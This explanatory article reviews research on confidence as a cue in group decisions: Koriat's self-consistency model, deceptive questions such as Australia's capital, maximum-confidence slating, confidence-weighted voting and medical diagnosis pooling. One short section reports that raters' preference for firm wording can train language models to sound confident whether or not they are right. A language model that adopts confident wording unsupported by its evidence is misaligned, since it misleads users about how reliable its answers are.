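# Confidence as a cue in group judgment, and when confident members are wrong

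## Confidence, accuracy and questions that mislead most people

When a group has to settle on one answer and cannot look it up, one cue its members use to decide whose opinion should count most is how sure each person seems. This cue is often good but occasionally very bad. Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, illustrates both cases in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012). When two people are deciding whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, the surer one is probably right, but when they are deciding whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the surer one is probably wrong.

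The capital of Australia is Canberra. A person who picks Sydney has probably heard of it all their life and feels little doubt, while a person who picks Canberra may be relying on a half-remembered quiz answer. Both can be just as honest and careful about Australia as they were about Norway, but following the more confident one, a good policy for the Norway question, is now a bad one.

### Two ways for confidence to be accurate

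Confidence here means the probability a person gives to their own answer being right. Most of the experiments use two-choice questions with exactly one correct answer. On these questions, confidence runs from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%, because anyone less than 50% confident in an answer should have picked the other one. The capital-city examples come from an experiment in Koriat (2008), *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, in which 41 psychology students answered 105 general-knowledge questions alone at a computer. After each choice, they typed their confidence as a number from 50 to 100.

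Confidence ratings can be accurate in two different senses. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right, so about 80% of the answers a well-calibrated person gives at 80% confidence are correct. Researchers often use a cruder check, comparing a person's average confidence with their percentage of correct answers. The person is overconfident if the average is higher and underconfident if it is lower. The second sense, which psychologists call resolution, is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, points out that either can be excellent while the other is poor.

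In an invented example, Ruth, Tom and Ines answer the same ten two-choice questions. They give identical answers, and each gets seven right.

| Question | Their answer | Ruth's confidence | Tom's confidence | Ines's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | right | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | wrong | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | right | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | right | 70% | 100% | 60% |
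| 6 | wrong | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| 8 | right | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| 9 | right | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| 10 | wrong | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Overall | 70% right | average 70% | average 97% | average 70% |

Ruth has perfect calibration and no resolution. She knows that she gets about seven in ten of these questions right, but her confidence can't be used to tell which seven. Tom is badly overconfident, by 27 points, yet his resolution is perfect, so anyone who noticed his habits could learn that he is wrong when he says "90%". Ines's average confidence matches her score exactly, so she looks as well calibrated as Ruth if only the averages are compared. But her calibration at each confidence level is very poor and her resolution is reversed, because every answer she gives at 60% is right and every answer she gives at 90% or more is wrong.

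For a group choosing between two answers, resolution matters more than calibration because the group needs to know which answer deserves more trust. But the group is comparing confidence ratings from different people, who may use the scale differently. If Ruth and Tom disagree on a new question, Tom, who never goes below 90%, will sound surer whether or not his answer is better. When Koriat combined separate people's answers on paper, he first rescaled everyone's confidence to the same average and spread to remove such differences. People talking in a group can correct for them only by using what they happen to know about each other.

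### The confidence heuristic

A heuristic is a quick rule of thumb that is right often enough to be useful. The confidence heuristic is the rule of treating how confidently someone says something as a sign that it is true.

*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) uses two friends choosing a restaurant to illustrate the idea that knowledge makes people confident and confidence makes them persuasive. Ava's sister has eaten at both places and told her that one is much better, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava will probably state her preference more firmly than Ben will. Ben does well to take her firmness as evidence that she knows something and to go along with her. They then end up at the better restaurant, even if Ava never mentions what her sister told her.

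Confidence helps a group use its members' knowledge only if people are more confident when they know more and others respond to that confidence. If Ava sounded equally sure of everything, Ben could not tell from her tone when she knew the answer, and if he ignored her tone, he would not benefit from what she knew. Pulford and colleagues tested both conditions together in experiments on pairs of people, and found that the partner with the better evidence was usually both more confident and more persuasive.

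The name goes back to a 1995 paper by Thomas and McFadyen, who proposed the heuristic as a theory, without experiments. As Pulford and colleagues describe it, the paper treats conversation as a game between players who want the same outcome but hold information of different quality. Thomas and McFadyen assumed a social norm by which people express confidence in proportion to the strength of what they know. They showed mathematically that the heuristic then lets the players exchange information efficiently and reach the best joint decision. The theory is meant for cases where people cannot easily pass on the evidence itself, only how strong it feels. It also assumes that they share interests. A used-car dealer may be certain that a car has five good years left, and may know more about cars than the customer, but the customer has good reason to discount his confidence.

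Price and Stone arrived at the same phrase nine years later without knowing of the earlier paper, and they meant something slightly narrower by it. They used it for a listener's assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In the three experiments of *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), they asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, each of whom had given the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more. In the experiment that asked about accuracy, they also credited him with more correct calls. Price and Stone did not test whether more confident advisers actually know more, but in their experiments the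 assumption led students to the worse-calibrated adviser.

The two versions are compatible if the heuristic is the listener's assumption that confident people know more, and the assumption works when knowledge and confidence are linked. People differ in how strongly they make this assumption, and it can be reversed. Palmeira and Heath (2025) report in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that people who score as reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than very confident ones.

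A little arithmetic shows why the rule can be so good when its condition holds. Suppose that two answers start out equally likely, that two people have separate pieces of evidence, and that each person's confidence is an accurate reading of their own evidence. One puts probability *p* on Oslo and the other puts probability *q* on Copenhagen. Then the odds in favour of Oslo, taking both opinions into account, are

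*p*/(1 − *p*) divided by *q*/(1 − *q*).

The odds that the first person is right are greater than one exactly when their confidence, *p*, is greater than the second person's, *q*. If the first person is 90% sure and the second 60% sure, the odds are 9 divided by 1.5, or six to one, which gives Oslo a probability of about 86%. So when two people disagree and have only their confidence to go on, the best they can do is side with the surer one.

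These assumptions fail when people are asked to name Australia's capital. The confidence of those who answer Sydney does not accurately reflect any evidence about which city is the capital. Most of them also rely on the same general impression that Sydney is the important Australian city, so adding more of them to the group adds very little information.

### Consensually correct and deceptive questions

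Psychologists call a single test question an item. Koriat calls an item consensually correct if most people answer it correctly, as with Norway's capital, and consensually wrong if most people answer it wrongly, as with Australia's. Consensually wrong items are more commonly called deceptive items, a name that is also harder to confuse with "consensually correct".

A question is deceptive when the cues most people rely on point to the wrong answer, even if no one intended to mislead them. People learn, without being taught, that the city they have heard most about is usually the capital. This works for France, Japan and Norway but fails for Australia, whose capital is Canberra. Questions about which of two lines is longer can be deceptive in the same way, when the shapes make the shorter line look longer. Because people rely on different cues, a question can be deceptive for one population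 and easy for another. Schoolchildren in Canberra, for example, would presumably find Koriat's question easy.

Researchers can sort questions into these kinds only by seeing how people answer them. Koriat counted a question as having a consensus when at least 28 of his 41 students chose the same answer, a majority too large to attribute to chance. By that rule, 35 of the 105 questions were consensually correct, 13 were deceptive, and the other 57 had no consensus.

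On the 13 deceptive questions, the students were right 22.9% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, yet their average confidence was 69.2%. On the questions that divided them, they were right 52.6% of the time and their average confidence was 65.0%. So a feeling of difficulty does not warn people that a question is deceptive. If anything, a deceptive question feels slightly easier than one that is merely hard.

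Koriat measured resolution for each student with a correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a student's surer answers tend to be the right ones. It averaged 0.47 on the consensually correct questions and −0.24 on the deceptive ones. On the deceptive questions, the students behaved like Ines, though much less strongly. Of the 39 students whose answers allowed the comparison, 29 were surer, on average, when they were wrong. Koriat explains this with the self-consistency model, in which people feel sure when most of the considerations that come to mind favor the same answer, even if they all favor the wrong one.

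Koriat simulated pairs by taking the more confident person's answer to each question. As in the capital-city examples, the simulated pair did better than its better member on questions that most people get right, and worse than either member on questions that mislead most people.

These are tendencies, and a confident person can be an exception. In one of Koriat's experiments, a participant was completely certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia, because he had lived there. A group that included him and followed its most confident member would have got the question right. Following the most confident member fails on deceptive questions because few people who sound certain have knowledge like his, and the rest of the group often can't tell that he does unless he explains how he knows.

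The importance of these findings depends on how often deceptive questions come up. Koriat's 13 out of 105 is not a good estimate of this, because he looked for such questions, taking some from earlier studies that had used them and running several pretests to make sure he had enough. Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists have argued that researchers' preference for misleading questions is a large part of why people look so overconfident in the laboratory, and overconfidence does shrink or vanish when researchers sample questions to represent a whole domain. In everyday life, most factual questions are probably more like the Norway question than the Australia one. If so, trusting the more confident person is a sensible default, but it does not help someone who faces a question like the Australia one and cannot tell that it is misleading.

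### How raters' choices train language models

Confidence may also act as a cue where there is no group discussion. Companies that develop language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people called raters to choose the better of two replies to the same request. The companies use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any reply by predicting how much raters would like it. They then train the language model to produce replies that score highly.

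A rater who compares two answers on an unfamiliar subject is in a position similar to Ben's in the restaurant example. The wording of an answer may be the best evidence the rater has, but a language model's firm wording, unlike Ava's, need not reflect better information. If raters prefer the firmer answer even when it is wrong, the reward model can learn that preference, and training will then push the language model towards firm wording whether or not its answers are true.

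## Why confidence follows shared belief: the theory

Ava and Ben, the friends choosing a restaurant, are in what game theorists call a common-interest game. Both would most like to eat together at the better restaurant, then together at the worse one, and they would least like to fail to agree, because then neither gets a meal. Neither can gain by misleading the other, so their only problem is how to use what Ava knows in the decision.

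### Confidence as a signal between people who want the same thing

The problem is trivial if Ava can repeat what her sister told her, but other evidence is harder to put into words. Pulford and colleagues used faces in one experiment because people struggle to explain why two faces look alike. In Thomas and McFadyen's theory, speakers in such cases sound as sure as their information warrants, and listeners defer to the surer person. The pair then makes the choice that the better-informed person would have made alone. Thomas and McFadyen attribute the speakers' behavior to a social norm, while Pulford and colleagues suspect that it may be automatic.

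Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025), in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, tested what happens when interests diverge by asking 55 pairs of students to judge which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. On each trial, one player had a target that clearly matched one shape, and the other had a target midway between the two. The players earned 30 points each if both chose the right shape and 20 each if both chose the wrong one. If only one was right, that player earned 60 and the other got 10 or nothing. The better-informed player therefore had a reason to mislead their partner.

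The better-informed player opened the discussion with the right answer on 63% of trials and with the wrong one on 6%, and waited for the partner to suggest an answer on the other 31%. Players who lied from start to finish earned 54.2 points on average, against 36.0 for those who were honest throughout. Pulford and colleagues interpret the waiting as deception too, because the person who suggests an answer first usually seems more confident. This is doubtful for much of the 31%, because in the 2018 experiment with the same kind of shapes, where nobody could gain by misleading, the better-informed partner still let the other suggest an answer first on about 27% of trials.

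In a rough comparison, the less-informed player ended up with the right answer on 74% of trials in the 2025 experiment and about 85% in the 2018 one. So confidence lost some of its value when interests diverged, but far from all of it. Some of the loss came from listeners, who chose the wrong shape on a fifth of the trials in which their partner had told them the truth from the start.

In other settings, people raise or lower their stated confidence to gain an advantage. Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013) had people state how well they thought they had done on an IQ test before deciding whether to compete against each other. Men overstated their confidence when it helped to deter a rival from competing, and both men and women understated it when it helped to encourage a rival to compete.

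Common interests don't guarantee that confidence will be informative. In *Confidence and Communication*, Grabova (2023) studies a game in which two people try to inform a third, and all three benefit if the more skilful of the two does the talking. A person who overestimates their own skill may talk when they should leave it to the other. Nobody is lying, but the speaker's confidence is a poor guide to what they know. Thomas and McFadyen assume that knowledge produces confidence, which leaves open the psychological question of how it does so and when it doesn't.

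### Where confidence comes from

Koriat's answer grew out of a 1975 study in which he gave people pairs of opposites from unfamiliar languages, such as *tuun* and *luk*, and asked them to match the words to English pairs, such as *deep* and *shallow*. People did better than chance, as earlier studies had found, perhaps because some sounds seem to suit some meanings. They also seemed able to tell when they were right. Matches they rated as totally wild guesses were right 53.6% of the time, compared with 65.9% for those they rated as reasonably likely to be right. This was puzzling because it is hard to see how people who have never encountered a language could tell which of their guesses about it are correct.

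In studies like Koriat's first, most people choose the right answer to most questions, so the right answer is usually also the popular one. He therefore ran a second study in 1976 that included many word pairs on which people were likely to agree on the wrong match. Confidence followed the popular match. On pairs that misled most people, those who chose the wrong match were more confident than those who chose the right one, and on pairs with no clear majority, confidence was unrelated to being right.

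According to the consensuality principle, people's confidence in an answer rises with the share of people who would choose it, whether or not it is correct. Participants in these studies did not know what anyone else had answered. Later studies found the same pattern in general-knowledge questions, memory for sentences, geography and predictions of how other people will respond. *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* (Koriat, 2011) extended it to perception, including comparisons of the lengths of irregular lines. This was a useful test because other researchers had claimed that confidence in perception and confidence in memory rest on different processes.

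Koriat explains the link between confidence and shared belief with the self-consistency model. A person facing a two-choice question draws a small sample of clues, which may be facts, associations, images or hunches, and chooses the answer that most of the sample favours. Their confidence depends on how consistently the sample supports that answer. People with similar experience draw from largely the same stock of clues, though any two of them may draw different ones.

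Suppose each person draws three clues at random and 70% of the stock favours one of the two answers. The chance that all three clues favour that answer is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. The chances of the other cases can be worked out in a similar way.

| Clues for the favoured answer | Chance of this sample | Answer the person gives | Sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 3 | 34.3% | favoured | unanimous |
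| 2 of 3 | 44.1% | favoured | split |
| 1 of 3 | 18.9% | other | split |
| 0 of 3 | 2.7% | other | unanimous |

The first two rows add up to 78.4%, the share of people who choose the favoured answer. Of these, 43.75% (34.3 out of 78.4) have a unanimous sample and feel very sure. Of the 21.6% who choose the other answer, only 12.5% (2.7 out of 21.6) have a unanimous sample. So people who give the popular answer are more often sure of it, even though each has seen only three clues and knows nothing about anyone else's.

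Now take two such people and adopt the answer of the surer one, tossing a coin if they disagree and are equally sure. This is the two-person case of maximum-confidence slating, the rule of always taking the most confident member's answer. There are three ways for the pair to end up with the favoured answer:

- Both choose it, which happens 61.47% of the time.
- They disagree and the person who chose it is surer, which happens 12.97% of the time.
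- They disagree, are equally sure, and the coin goes its way, which happens 9.26% of the time.

These add up to 83.7%. The person who chose the other answer is the surer of the two only 2.38% of the time. If the favoured answer is true, following the surer person raises accuracy from 78.4% to 83.7%. If it is false, accuracy falls from 21.6% to 16.3%. The rule simply picks the popular answer more often than one person would, whether or not that answer is true.

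The same example shows why people feel so sure of answers to deceptive questions. Suppose that people report the share of their clues that back their answer as their confidence. A unanimous sample then gives 100% and a split one gives 67%, for an average of 79%. That nearly matches the 78.4% of people who are correct if the favoured answer is true, but far exceeds the 21.6% who are correct if it is false. Even if the stock is evenly divided and people are in effect guessing, their average confidence is 75%, because any sample of three has a majority of at least two to one.

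Koriat puts this in terms of reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if it comes out the same each time and valid if it measures the right thing. Bathroom scales that always show three kilos too many are reliable but not valid. People's confidence roughly reflects how likely they would be to give the same answer again, but they take it as the chance that the answer is correct. This usually does little harm because people learn their clues from the world, so most clues point to the correct answer.

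In Koriat's view, people rate their confidence by how the choice went, such as how torn they felt and how long it took, rather than by literally counting clues. In his general-knowledge study, people gave right answers faster than wrong ones on consensually correct questions, but more slowly on deceptive ones. Because a quick, easy answer feels correct, the wrong answer tends to feel correct on deceptive questions.

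The sampling idea also explains why the same person sometimes answers the same question differently. Koriat reports that when people answer a question on several occasions, they are surer when they give their own more frequent answer. If people draw a fresh sample each time, an unusual answer comes from an unusual sample, which is seldom one-sided, so people are less sure of it. This variation would be odd if confidence came from fixed knowledge about the question.

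### Counting votes by their confidence

Suppose a group of three or more takes its members' confidence at face value. How much should each vote count? Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2020), in *Group Decisions Based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting*, set out the mathematically best rule, which goes back to work from the early 1980s. If *c* is a member's confidence, that member's vote has the weight

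ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)),

the natural logarithm of the odds that the member is right. The group adds up the weights on each side and takes the answer with the larger total. The rule extends the odds calculation for two people who disagree about the capital of Norway to a group of any size. When people have separate evidence, their odds multiply, and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. A pure guess, at 50%, has a weight of zero, and the weight grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%.

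In Meyen and colleagues' example, three students must decide whether a suspect is guilty. One is 76% confident that the suspect is innocent, and the other two are each 51% confident that the suspect is guilty. A simple majority would find the suspect guilty. But the first student's vote weighs ln(0.76/0.24), or 1.15, and the other two weigh ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04 each. The total is 1.15 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 1.07 in favour of innocence. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*T*)) converts a total *T* back into a probability, here about 75%, which is about a point below the first student's confidence. It would take 29 dissenters at 51% to outvote that student.

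Moderately confident dissenters count for much more. If the other two students were each 65% confident, each of their votes would weigh 0.62, and together they would narrowly overrule the student at 76%. Slating would still choose the most confident student's answer. With only two members, the rules give the same answer because the more confident member's vote always weighs more.

Weighted voting is the best possible rule if members' confidence is calibrated and their errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Meyen and colleagues give the example of several radiologists who all diagnose a patient from the same x-ray. A poor image can mislead all of them, and in the worst case their opinions together carry no more information than one. To meet both conditions in their experiment, they had each group member watch a different series of red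 and blue discs and judge what kind of coin had produced all the discs. Earlier research had found that people's confidence on this task is well calibrated.

The three-clue example shows how deceptive questions break both conditions. In a long quiz, the stock of clues might favour the true answer by 70% to 30% on three-quarters of the questions, and the false answer by the same margin on the rest. Nobody can tell which kind of question they are facing.

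Over the whole quiz, people with unanimous samples are right 71% of the time, and people with split samples are right 60% of the time. Someone who learned these figures from long experience and reported them as their confidence would be perfectly calibrated over the quiz. But on the deceptive questions, people with unanimous samples are right only 7% of the time, so their 71% confidence is far too high.

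People's errors are not independent either. Each person gets 35.8% of the questions wrong. If errors were independent, two people would both be wrong on 12.8% of the questions, but in this quiz they are both wrong on 18.9%, because the deceptive questions mislead both of them. The gap matters more as the group grows. Suppose ten people all have unanimous samples in favour of the same answer and each reports 71% confidence. Weighted voting puts the chance that they are right above 99.9%, but the actual chance is 75%. Their samples leave almost no doubt about which answer the stock favours, but the stock favours the true answer on only three questions in four, so adding more people cannot raise the group's accuracy above 75%.

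### What the theories predict differently

On questions that most people get right, all three theories imply much the same advice, to listen to the surer person. This is why the earlier studies, in which people were mostly right, could not show whether confidence follows truth or popularity. The theories' predictions differ on deceptive questions. If Thomas and McFadyen's assumptions hold, the surer of two people who disagree has better information. Under the self-consistency model, the surer person is more likely to be the one giving the popular answer, which is wrong on a deceptive question.

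The theories also suggest different remedies. If confidence misleads because a speaker has something to gain, a group can fix the problem by aligning its members' interests or by discounting speakers who stand to benefit. Weighted voting needs members who know how often they are right and who got their information from different sources. The self-consistency model offers less hope, because honest, cooperative people who are well calibrated in general will still go wrong together on deceptive questions if they rely on the same clues. A member with different experience might help, such as someone who grew up in Canberra when the question is about Australia's capital.

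The theories also differ about larger groups. If members have independent evidence, each new member brings the group closer to the truth, but if they draw on a shared stock of clues, each new member mostly makes it clearer which answer those clues favour. Koriat's *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015) applies this reasoning to discussion. Because each person draws only a few clues, people who give the same answer may have different reasons for it, which they can combine when they talk. On an ordinary question, combining reasons should help the group more than following its most confident member. On a deceptive question it should hurt more, since most of the extra reasons also point to the wrong answer.

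### Objections to the self-consistency model

The clues are hard to observe because many are hunches or images that people can't put into words, so researchers have to infer what the stock contains from people's answers. If 78.4% of people choose an answer, the model can fit this by assuming 70% of the clues favour it and each person drew three, but other combinations of stock and sample size would fit equally well. If the model explained only these percentages, it would be close to circular. The results on speed and repeated answers matter because they test the model on data other than those percentages, though they don't show that people have anything like a countable stock of clues in their heads.

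The model also treats all clues as equal. Koriat says that confidence reflects how many considerations are for and against an answer, regardless of their meaning or importance. This is hard to reconcile with the man who was certain about Canberra because he had lived there. That one clue settled the question, and no number of vague associations with Sydney should have made him doubt it. The model is best understood as an account of how people answer when they don't really know, which is most of the time in these experiments.

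Koriat's own work raises a further difficulty. In one experiment, people who had to list four reasons for their answer were less confident than people who had to list one. If confidence depended on how many clues supported an answer, four reasons should have made people surer. His explanation is that finding four reasons is hard, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the answer is shaky. This fits his view that people go by how the choice felt, but it also means clue-counting is at best an idealisation of how people arrive at their confidence.

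Some memory researchers offer a rival account, in which people base their confidence directly on the strength of a memory. That may work for recognising a face, but it can't explain the word-matching results, because people have no memories of languages they have never encountered. A more serious rival, which Fleming and Daw apply to simple laboratory decisions, defines confidence as a person's estimate of the probability that their decision is correct. On this view, people do try to judge their accuracy, and they go wrong when their evidence is misleading. Koriat (2024) still maintains that confidence reflects the reliability of a choice and only indirectly its accuracy.

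Deceptive questions don't settle this dispute, because someone who worked out the probability perfectly from three misleading clues would also be confident and wrong. Questions without a correct answer provide better evidence. Koriat notes that the self-consistency model's predictions also hold for social attitudes, where there is no accuracy to estimate. This is some evidence for his view, though people may mean something different by "sure" when talking about an attitude than about a fact.

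The most important objection for groups comes from Trouche, Sander and Mercier, who argued in 2014 that when a problem has a provable answer, good arguments matter more than confidence, so a group can adopt a correct answer even if the person who holds it is less sure than those who are wrong. Koriat accepts that sound arguments can change people's minds, and points out that confidence itself rests partly on arguments. But he doubts that sound arguments protect groups on questions like the ones he studied, where a member with the right answer often cannot prove it and faulty arguments for the wrong one can be quite convincing.

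## Taking the most confident answer without discussion: simulated groups

People who discuss a question pass on evidence, argue, and sometimes give way out of politeness. To find out what confidence contributes by itself, researchers collect people's answers separately, without discussion, and combine them using a fixed rule. Koriat tried this in 2012, after Bahrami and colleagues had found that pairs who discussed a visual task could outperform their better member, apparently because the partners told each other how sure they were. If that was the reason, taking the surer partner's answer should be enough, even if the two never talk.

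### How slating works

In maximum-confidence slating, everyone answers the same two-choice questions alone and rates their confidence in each answer. Koriat then shifted and rescaled each person's ratings so that their average and spread matched those of the whole sample.

Tom, from the invented example, says 100% when he is right and 90% when he is wrong. In a sample whose ratings average 75% with a standard deviation of 12 points, rescaling turns his 100% into about 83% and his 90% into about 57%. A partner whose rescaled confidence is 70% will now overrule Tom only when he is wrong. Rescaling would not work for Ruth, who says 70% every time, because her ratings have no spread. Koriat had to exclude a participant who said 50% every time, along with the person he had matched her with.

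Koriat next formed virtual pairs of people who had scored about equally well. For each question, he gave the more confident member's answer to one imaginary participant and the other member's answer to a second. He then compared the scores of the two real members and the two imaginary participants.

Slating makes a difference only on questions where the members disagree. The imaginary participants share out the same answers as the real ones, so their two scores add up to the same total, and the surer answers gain only what the less sure ones lose.

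### Questions chosen without a trick

Koriat began with questions that he had not chosen to be misleading. In the visual task, 40 students saw two displays of six striped patches, each for about a fifth of a second, and said which display contained a patch with higher contrast than the rest. They did this 256 times. Among the 19 pairs he could use, the more confident answers were right 69.88% of the time, against 67.82% for the better member. The gain was only two points, but it appeared in 18 of the 19 pairs. Adding a third person and taking the most confident answer of the three raised the score to 71.88%.

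The gain is small because confidence is a weak guide when two people disagree. The members of a pair disagreed on about 99 of the 256 trials, and the more confident one was right on roughly 56% of those (calculated from figures in Koriat's supplement).

Confidence helped more with general knowledge. Koriat randomly paired 45 European countries and asked 60 students which country in each pair had the larger area or the larger population. The more confident answers were right 81.44% of the time on area, compared with 78.44% for the better member, and 81.96% compared with 79.67% on population. Groups of three reached 83.41% on area and 82.96% on population. On area questions where two students disagreed, the more confident one was right about 63% of the time, by the same kind of calculation. Koriat found the same pattern with the raw confidence ratings in both the visual and country tasks, so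 the result does not depend on the rescaling.

### Questions that mislead most people

The self-consistency model predicts that slating will backfire when most people are wrong. To test this, Koriat reanalysed his earlier data on 80 students, who had judged either which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. He had used a pilot study to include plenty of deceptive pairs. Most of the students were wrong on 8 of the 40 line pairs and 16 of the 40 shape pairs. He also reanalysed the general-knowledge questions that include the capitals of Norway and Australia.

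| Task | Better member | Other member | Surer answers | Less sure answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines, consensually correct | 81.58% | 80.59% | 85.03% | 77.14% |
| Lines, deceptive | 25.00% | 26.31% | 17.10% | 34.21% |
| Shapes, consensually correct | 83.33% | 84.58% | 86.67% | 81.25% |
| Shapes, deceptive | 28.13% | 24.06% | 22.50% | 29.69% |
| General knowledge, consensually correct | 80.57% | 79.71% | 85.57% | 74.71% |
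| General knowledge, deceptive | 23.08% | 22.69% | 19.23% | 26.53% |

With lines and shapes combined, the more confident answers were right 85.87% of the time on consensually correct questions, compared with 82.48% for the better member. On deceptive questions, they were right only 19.87% of the time, compared with 26.60% for the better member. Taking the less confident member's answer gave the best score on deceptive questions, 31.89%. This is still far worse than tossing a coin, so a group that knew a question was deceptive would do much better to choose the answer most people reject.

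The pattern was the same but weaker for general-knowledge questions. Slating gained five points on the consensually correct questions and lost nearly four on the 13 deceptive ones, though that loss could have been due to chance.

### The break-even point

Whether slating pays depends on the mix of questions. On lines and shapes, it gained 3.39 points over the better member when most people were right and lost 6.73 points when most people were wrong. If a share *d* of the questions is deceptive, the average gain in points is

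3.39 × (1 − *d*) − 6.73 × *d*,

which is zero when *d* is 3.39/10.12, or about 33.5%. So slating beats the better member only if fewer than about a third of the questions are deceptive. This is simple arithmetic on the averages from one study, and Koriat does not report a break-even point himself.

The figure is about 30% for lines alone, 37% for shapes alone and 56% for general knowledge. The general-knowledge figure depends on the loss that may be due to chance, and it leaves out the 57 questions that had no clear majority.

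In the three-clue example, the gain and the loss were equal, which would put the break-even point at one half. For lines and shapes, the loss was larger, mainly because pairs disagreed on more than a third of the deceptive questions but only about a quarter of the others. When a pair disagreed, the surer member was wrong on deceptive questions (about two-thirds of the time) about as often as they were right on ordinary ones (a little under two-thirds).

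Koriat's random pairs of countries give some idea of how common deceptive questions are. On 9 of the 90 area questions and 8 of the 90 population questions, students who chose the wrong country were surer, on average, than those who chose the right one. Deceptive questions are defined by what the majority answers, not by confidence, but the two sets should largely overlap if confidence follows popularity. A rate of about one in ten is well under any of the break-even points.

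On the line questions, a fifth of which are deceptive, slating still scores about a point higher overall than the better member. On the shape questions, two-fifths of which are deceptive, it scores slightly lower. This supports Koriat's advice that someone who can't tell deceptive questions from the others will generally do well to take the more confident answer.

### What virtual pairs leave out

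Koriat sorted the line and shape questions after the fact, by whether most students had got them right. Individuals were therefore bound to score badly on the deceptive questions, which most students got wrong, but they didn't have to be more confident in their wrong answers. Confidence on those questions could have been unrelated to accuracy, or higher among the few who were right. So the main finding is not circular. It is less clean, though, because Koriat sorted the questions using the same students whose answers he then combined, and a question near the dividing line could have landed on either side by luck.

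The rule also works better when the two people in a pair are similarly skilled. If the weaker one happens to be more confident, the stronger one's better judgment is lost. Rescaling makes this more likely because it gives both people the same average confidence however much they know. This matters in medicine, where colleagues' skill can vary a lot. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018), Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues found that pooled readings of spine images beat every reader in the group when the readers were about equally good. When their skills differed too much, the group did worse than its best reader. The study did not combine readings by slating alone, but the reason for the difference also applies to slating.

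The rescaling requires a long record of each person's ratings, which people meeting to decide a single question don't have. The students also typed their confidence privately. Virtual pairs can show how informative confidence is, but not how people express it in front of others or whether their partners follow it.

### Two answers from one person

Koriat also paired answers from the same person. He gave 50 new students the line and shape tasks twice, a week apart, and for each question kept the answer the student was more confident in. He used the earlier students' answers to decide which questions were deceptive, so the same answers weren't used both to sort the questions and to test the method.

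On the consensually correct questions, the surer answers were right 82.54% of the time, compared with an average of 81.24% for the two sessions. On the deceptive ones they were right 24.06% of the time, against an average of 25.00%, a difference that could easily be chance. The effects are smaller than for virtual pairs because people mostly give the same answer again. The correlation between one student's answers in the two sessions was 0.63, compared with 0.02 between the two members of a virtual pair, so there were fewer disagreements for the rule to settle.

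Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to doctors in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*. They used data on 102 radiologists who had judged the same mammograms three to nine months apart, and 13 specialists who had read 300 X-rays of the lower spine twice. The radiologists changed their minds on about a fifth of the images and the spine specialists on about an eighth. Taking the more confident of two conflicting diagnoses was clearly more accurate than choosing between them at random.

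The harm the theory predicts on deceptive cases did not appear. On images that most of the doctors had misread, the more confident diagnosis was about as accurate as the first one. Litvinova and colleagues suggest that changes between the sessions may have obscured the result, since the spine specialists were more accurate and more confident the second time. For those specialists, always keeping the second diagnosis worked as well as keeping the more confident one.

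All the repeated mammograms also came from women who turned out not to have cancer, so the radiologists' errors were false alarms, and the data cannot show whether following the more confident reading would lead a radiologist to miss a tumour. In a smaller study, *The Wisdom of the Confident Crowd in Medical Image Decision-making*, Hasan and Trueblood (2022) found that keeping the more confident of two classifications of the same cell image helped both students and medical professionals.

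### Larger groups and the majority vote

With three or more people, a group can also count heads. The three-clue example, in which 70% of the clues favour one answer, shows how the two methods compare. With a coin settling any ties, these are the chances that the group ends up with the favoured answer:

| Number of people | Most confident member | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 83.7% | 78.4% |
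| 3 | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| 4 | 89.1% | 88.0% |
| 5 | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| Very many | 92.7% | almost 100% |

The accuracy of slating levels off as groups grow because a large group always contains several people with unanimous samples. They are all equally sure, so the rule has to pick one at random, and its accuracy can be no higher than that of the typical answer given with complete confidence. A majority vote uses everybody's answer, so it keeps getting closer to what the stock of clues favours. If the stock favours the wrong answer, a large group that votes will almost always be wrong, while one that follows a confident member has a small chance of being right.

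Medical students show a similar pattern. *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* (Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues, 2017) used diagnoses from 285 students who had each examined six simulated patients with breathing trouble. The students could order tests, then chose among about 20 diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers used a computer to form thousands of random groups and compared three ways to settle on a diagnosis: taking the most confident student's, the most common one, or that of the student furthest along in training.

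A student working alone was right 55% of the time. Taking the more confident of two students' diagnoses added 10 percentage points, and taking the most common diagnosis among five added 22. The confidence rule did best in groups of up to four. In larger groups, taking the most common diagnosis did best. Its accuracy kept rising up to groups of 25, while the confidence rule stopped improving at a much smaller size.

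Both rules helped with all six patients, even the one whom only 36% of the students diagnosed correctly. When 64% of people get a two-choice question wrong, they all give the same wrong answer. With 20 choices, the errors can be spread over many diagnoses, so the correct one may still be the most common even if only a third of the students give it. A two-choice question that most people get wrong is therefore more likely to mislead a group, as the Canberra question does, than a difficult question with many possible answers.

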